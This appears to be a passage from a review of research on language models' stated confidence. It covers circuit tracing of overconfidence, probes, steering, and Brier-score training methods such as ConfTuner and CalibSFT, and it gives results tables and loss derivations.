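In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two instruction-tuned models with three billion parameters each, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. They asked the models to answer factual questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and measured how the model's preference for high figures over low ones changed. They kept the cases in which this preference dropped sharply and traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference.

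Removing the 3,000 most important connections in each model, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures. The important components were largely the same across all three sets of questions.

The researchers then checked whether these components respond to truth. In one example, the question is what Henry Feilden's occupation was, and Qwen's wrong answer is "architect". The last column gives the average change in the preference for high figures across all such cases.

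| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements reduced confidence by about the same amount. In these cases the model favoured its own answer, and a true alternative received no more confidence than an absurd one. This effect differs from the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues obtained by moving an answer between turns, because the replacements occupied the same place in the conversation as the original.

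Zhao, He and colleagues then steered ten components away from high confidence. On PopQA, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Much of this improvement seems to come from correcting the average confidence. When the researchers increased the steering strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger setting must have made the confidence figures less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, reached an ECE of 0.008. The steering is therefore more useful as evidence about the circuit than as a calibration method, and the researchers present it that way.

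### Whether the three accounts agree

Kumaran and colleagues' finding that stated confidence comes from an internal assessment can be reconciled with the other two studies, which find it detached from accuracy, because an internal assessment can be mediocre. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that its stated confidence is related to accuracy, but the cached-retrieval account does not require that relationship to be close.

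The studies also measured different things. Gemma rated an answer it could see, whereas Miao and Ungar's models forecast their success on a problem they had been told not to solve. Zhao, He and colleagues selected errors for which the right answer lowered the model's confidence and set aside those for which it raised confidence. When they later traced the second group, none of the ten most important components matched those from the first. Their result therefore describes one kind of overconfident mistake. The same model apparently has other components that can favour a right answer over its own wrong one.

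The findings are consistent with each other if a model forms a rough assessment of its answer and other components raise the confidence it states. This is a guess until someone runs all three analyses on the same model and questions.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

Successful probes are the main support for the idea of a readout failure, but the model may not use the information that a probe can read. For example, Kumaran and colleagues' probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break, even though neither steering nor copying activations there affected the reply.

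A probe can also combine information that the model never combines. For example, the activations may record that a question is about an obscure village, because the model needs this to continue the text sensibly. A probe trained on graded answers may learn that the model usually gets such questions wrong. The model has had no comparable training, and may have no mechanism that lowers its confidence when a topic is obscure. In that case, the activations contain the information needed for a good confidence estimate, but only the probe makes that estimate.

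Steering shows that a direction in the model's activations can change a reply. This is stronger evidence of a causal role, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction in the same way when it answers ordinary prompts. Further training offers a different test. If a model learns to state better confidences on subjects that the training didn't cover, its earlier replies must have left out something it could use. But the training data also teach the model about its failures, so an improvement doesn't prove that it already had a complete assessment before training.

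### A loss that rewards truthful figures

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on confidence labels calculated from groups of similar questions. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need such labels, only the model's answer to each question and whether that answer was right.

After the answer, the model gives probabilities to the possible confidences 0%, 1%, and so on up to 100%. If $q_i$ is its probability of stating $i$% and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

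$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model can expect, given how often it would state each figure. To see why it rewards the truth, suppose the answer has a probability $\eta$ of being right and the model states $c$. The average loss is

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the first is smallest when $c = \eta$. The best strategy is therefore to put all the probability on the figure nearest to $\eta$. For example, a model with a two-thirds chance of being right should always state 67%.

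Some other reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its average would be $\eta(1-c) + (1-\eta)c = \eta + c(1-2\eta)$. For any $\eta$ above one half, this average falls as $c$ rises, so a model that was right 60% of the time would minimize its loss by stating 100% confidence.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which took about four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on four tests not used in training: school mathematics, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions need several implicit steps of reasoning. The last two columns show average results on those four tests.

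| Before and after ConfTuner | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tests: ECE | New tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The rise in AUROC on the new tests matters most here, because lowering confidence across the board couldn't produce it. On school mathematics, Llama went from 0.503, no better than chance, to 0.701. Llama's average ECE over all five tests was 0.108 with ConfTuner, compared with 0.239 and 0.249 with two earlier training methods, LACIE and SaySelf. But the derivation guarantees truthful figures only if training reaches the minimum, and Qwen was still 42 points off on the test it had trained for.

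The learned ability also carried over from percentages to words, so it was evidently not specific to the numerical format. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 before training.

They also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Over the five tests, its ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, while GPT-4o's own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.595. The Llama model did better on both measures, although it is smaller and had no access to GPT-4o's activations. This suggests that confidence training partly teaches a model to recognize hard questions and doubtful-looking answers, neither of which requires self-knowledge.

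### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner adjusts the confidence attached to answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained both at once by reinforcement learning. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leaves the stated confidence free to drift. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

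$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability, even though it could avoid the penalty by giving a hopeless answer with 0% confidence. By the same algebra as before, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average if the model states $c = p$, which rises with $p$.

The logarithmic score, another common reward for truthful probabilities, fails here because it can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt. If training adds $\log c$ to a reward of 1 for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ to a reward of 0 for a wrong one, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns $0.5 + \log 0.5 = -0.19$ on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0.

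The main experiment started from the base version of Qwen2.5 (7B) and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text. The researchers removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from some questions and left both in for others. The last two columns are averages over six other tests of facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tests: AUROC | Other tests: ECE |
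|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| The same, separate 7B classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model in the second row was 63.0% accurate on HotpotQA and 53.9% accurate on the other tests. Its ECEs are exactly 100% minus those accuracies, as they would be if it always stated 100% confidence. Adding the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%) and raised it slightly on the other tests (56.2%). The stated confidence became informative on both.

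The gain on HotpotQA may come partly from the missing paragraphs. A model can learn to state low confidence whenever the text doesn't contain the answer, which takes careful reading but little self-assessment. That can't explain the AUROC of 0.68 on the other tests, where the trained model also beat the separate classifier. But an average gap of 21 points is large, so the model's ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than its confidence levels.

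The linear probe on the final layer had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA, which is evidence against the claim that good information about accuracy is always there in a simple form. But the token probabilities of the same model's answers reached 0.72, so the information existed and the probe missed it. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, just as a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses it.

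### A preregistered failure and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried ordinary fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Its author preregistered the method and a rule for when to stop. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, so that Gemma wouldn't learn false answers.

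On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. This happened because the filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so Gemma could fit the remaining 1,107 examples well by stating 95% confidence every time.

The author then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control run with the same answers but shuffled confidences, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. A linear probe on the original model's activations had reached 0.805 with the planned settings and 0.837 with the best ones, which suggests that the trained replies still left some information out.

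The new confidences were almost all either 5% or 95%, in nearly equal numbers. Gemma was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, so the two figures were off by about 17 and 18 points. The training targets had encouraged these extreme confidences, because Gemma had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong.

Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The filtered run had lost just as much, so training on false answers can't be the main reason. On MMLU, which the training didn't include, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Reported accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but a few thousand trivia questions could hardly have taught the model that much. The MMLU results are hard to interpret because the trained model wrote its replies in a different format and the author used a different program to read them.

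The paper describes the method as compressing agreement between ten samples into one reply, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for that agreement. But it counts correct answers rather than matching ones, which requires the answer key. Real agreement between samples would score lower, because models often repeat their mistakes. The useful lesson is that a model can't learn when to state low confidence from training examples that hardly ever contain it.

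### When the right figure never comes up

Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because the model learns only from replies it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3 (8B), Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 (7B). Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values for wrong answers as well as right ones.

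They then trained Qwen3 with Damani and colleagues' reward. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly gave the same few confidence figures, and training changed how often it gave each one until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. It didn't get better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

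The mathematics of the update explains why this is hard to escape. Let $\pi_i$ be the model's probability of stating figure $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all the figures. The adjustable score $\eta_i$ behind that probability has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards a confidence figure it rarely states, even when that figure is much better than its usual one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 40% in the other. The push towards 40% is about 0.003. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. In practice the model may get no signal, since only about 8% of groups of eight replies would contain the rare figure.

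Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the replies to a question are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target still matches the success rate, since $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, but right and wrong answers no longer share a label as they did in CalibratedMath.

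Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0% or 100%, Wang, Luo and colleagues draw equal numbers of replies for each target value. They train the model on the confidences of all these replies, but on the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones. This keeps the examples of failure that were discarded in the first Gemma run, without training the model to imitate them.

They tested CalibSFT with five methods of reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning outside the training data. They report that it lowered calibration error and improved the ranking with all five, at comparable accuracy. The rewards already favoured truthful confidence and CalibSFT still improved the results, so the earlier shortfall wasn't simply a limit on what the models could represent. But the fine-tuning also supplies 50 graded attempts at every training question, a detailed record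 of the model's failures that no prompt in ordinary use contains.
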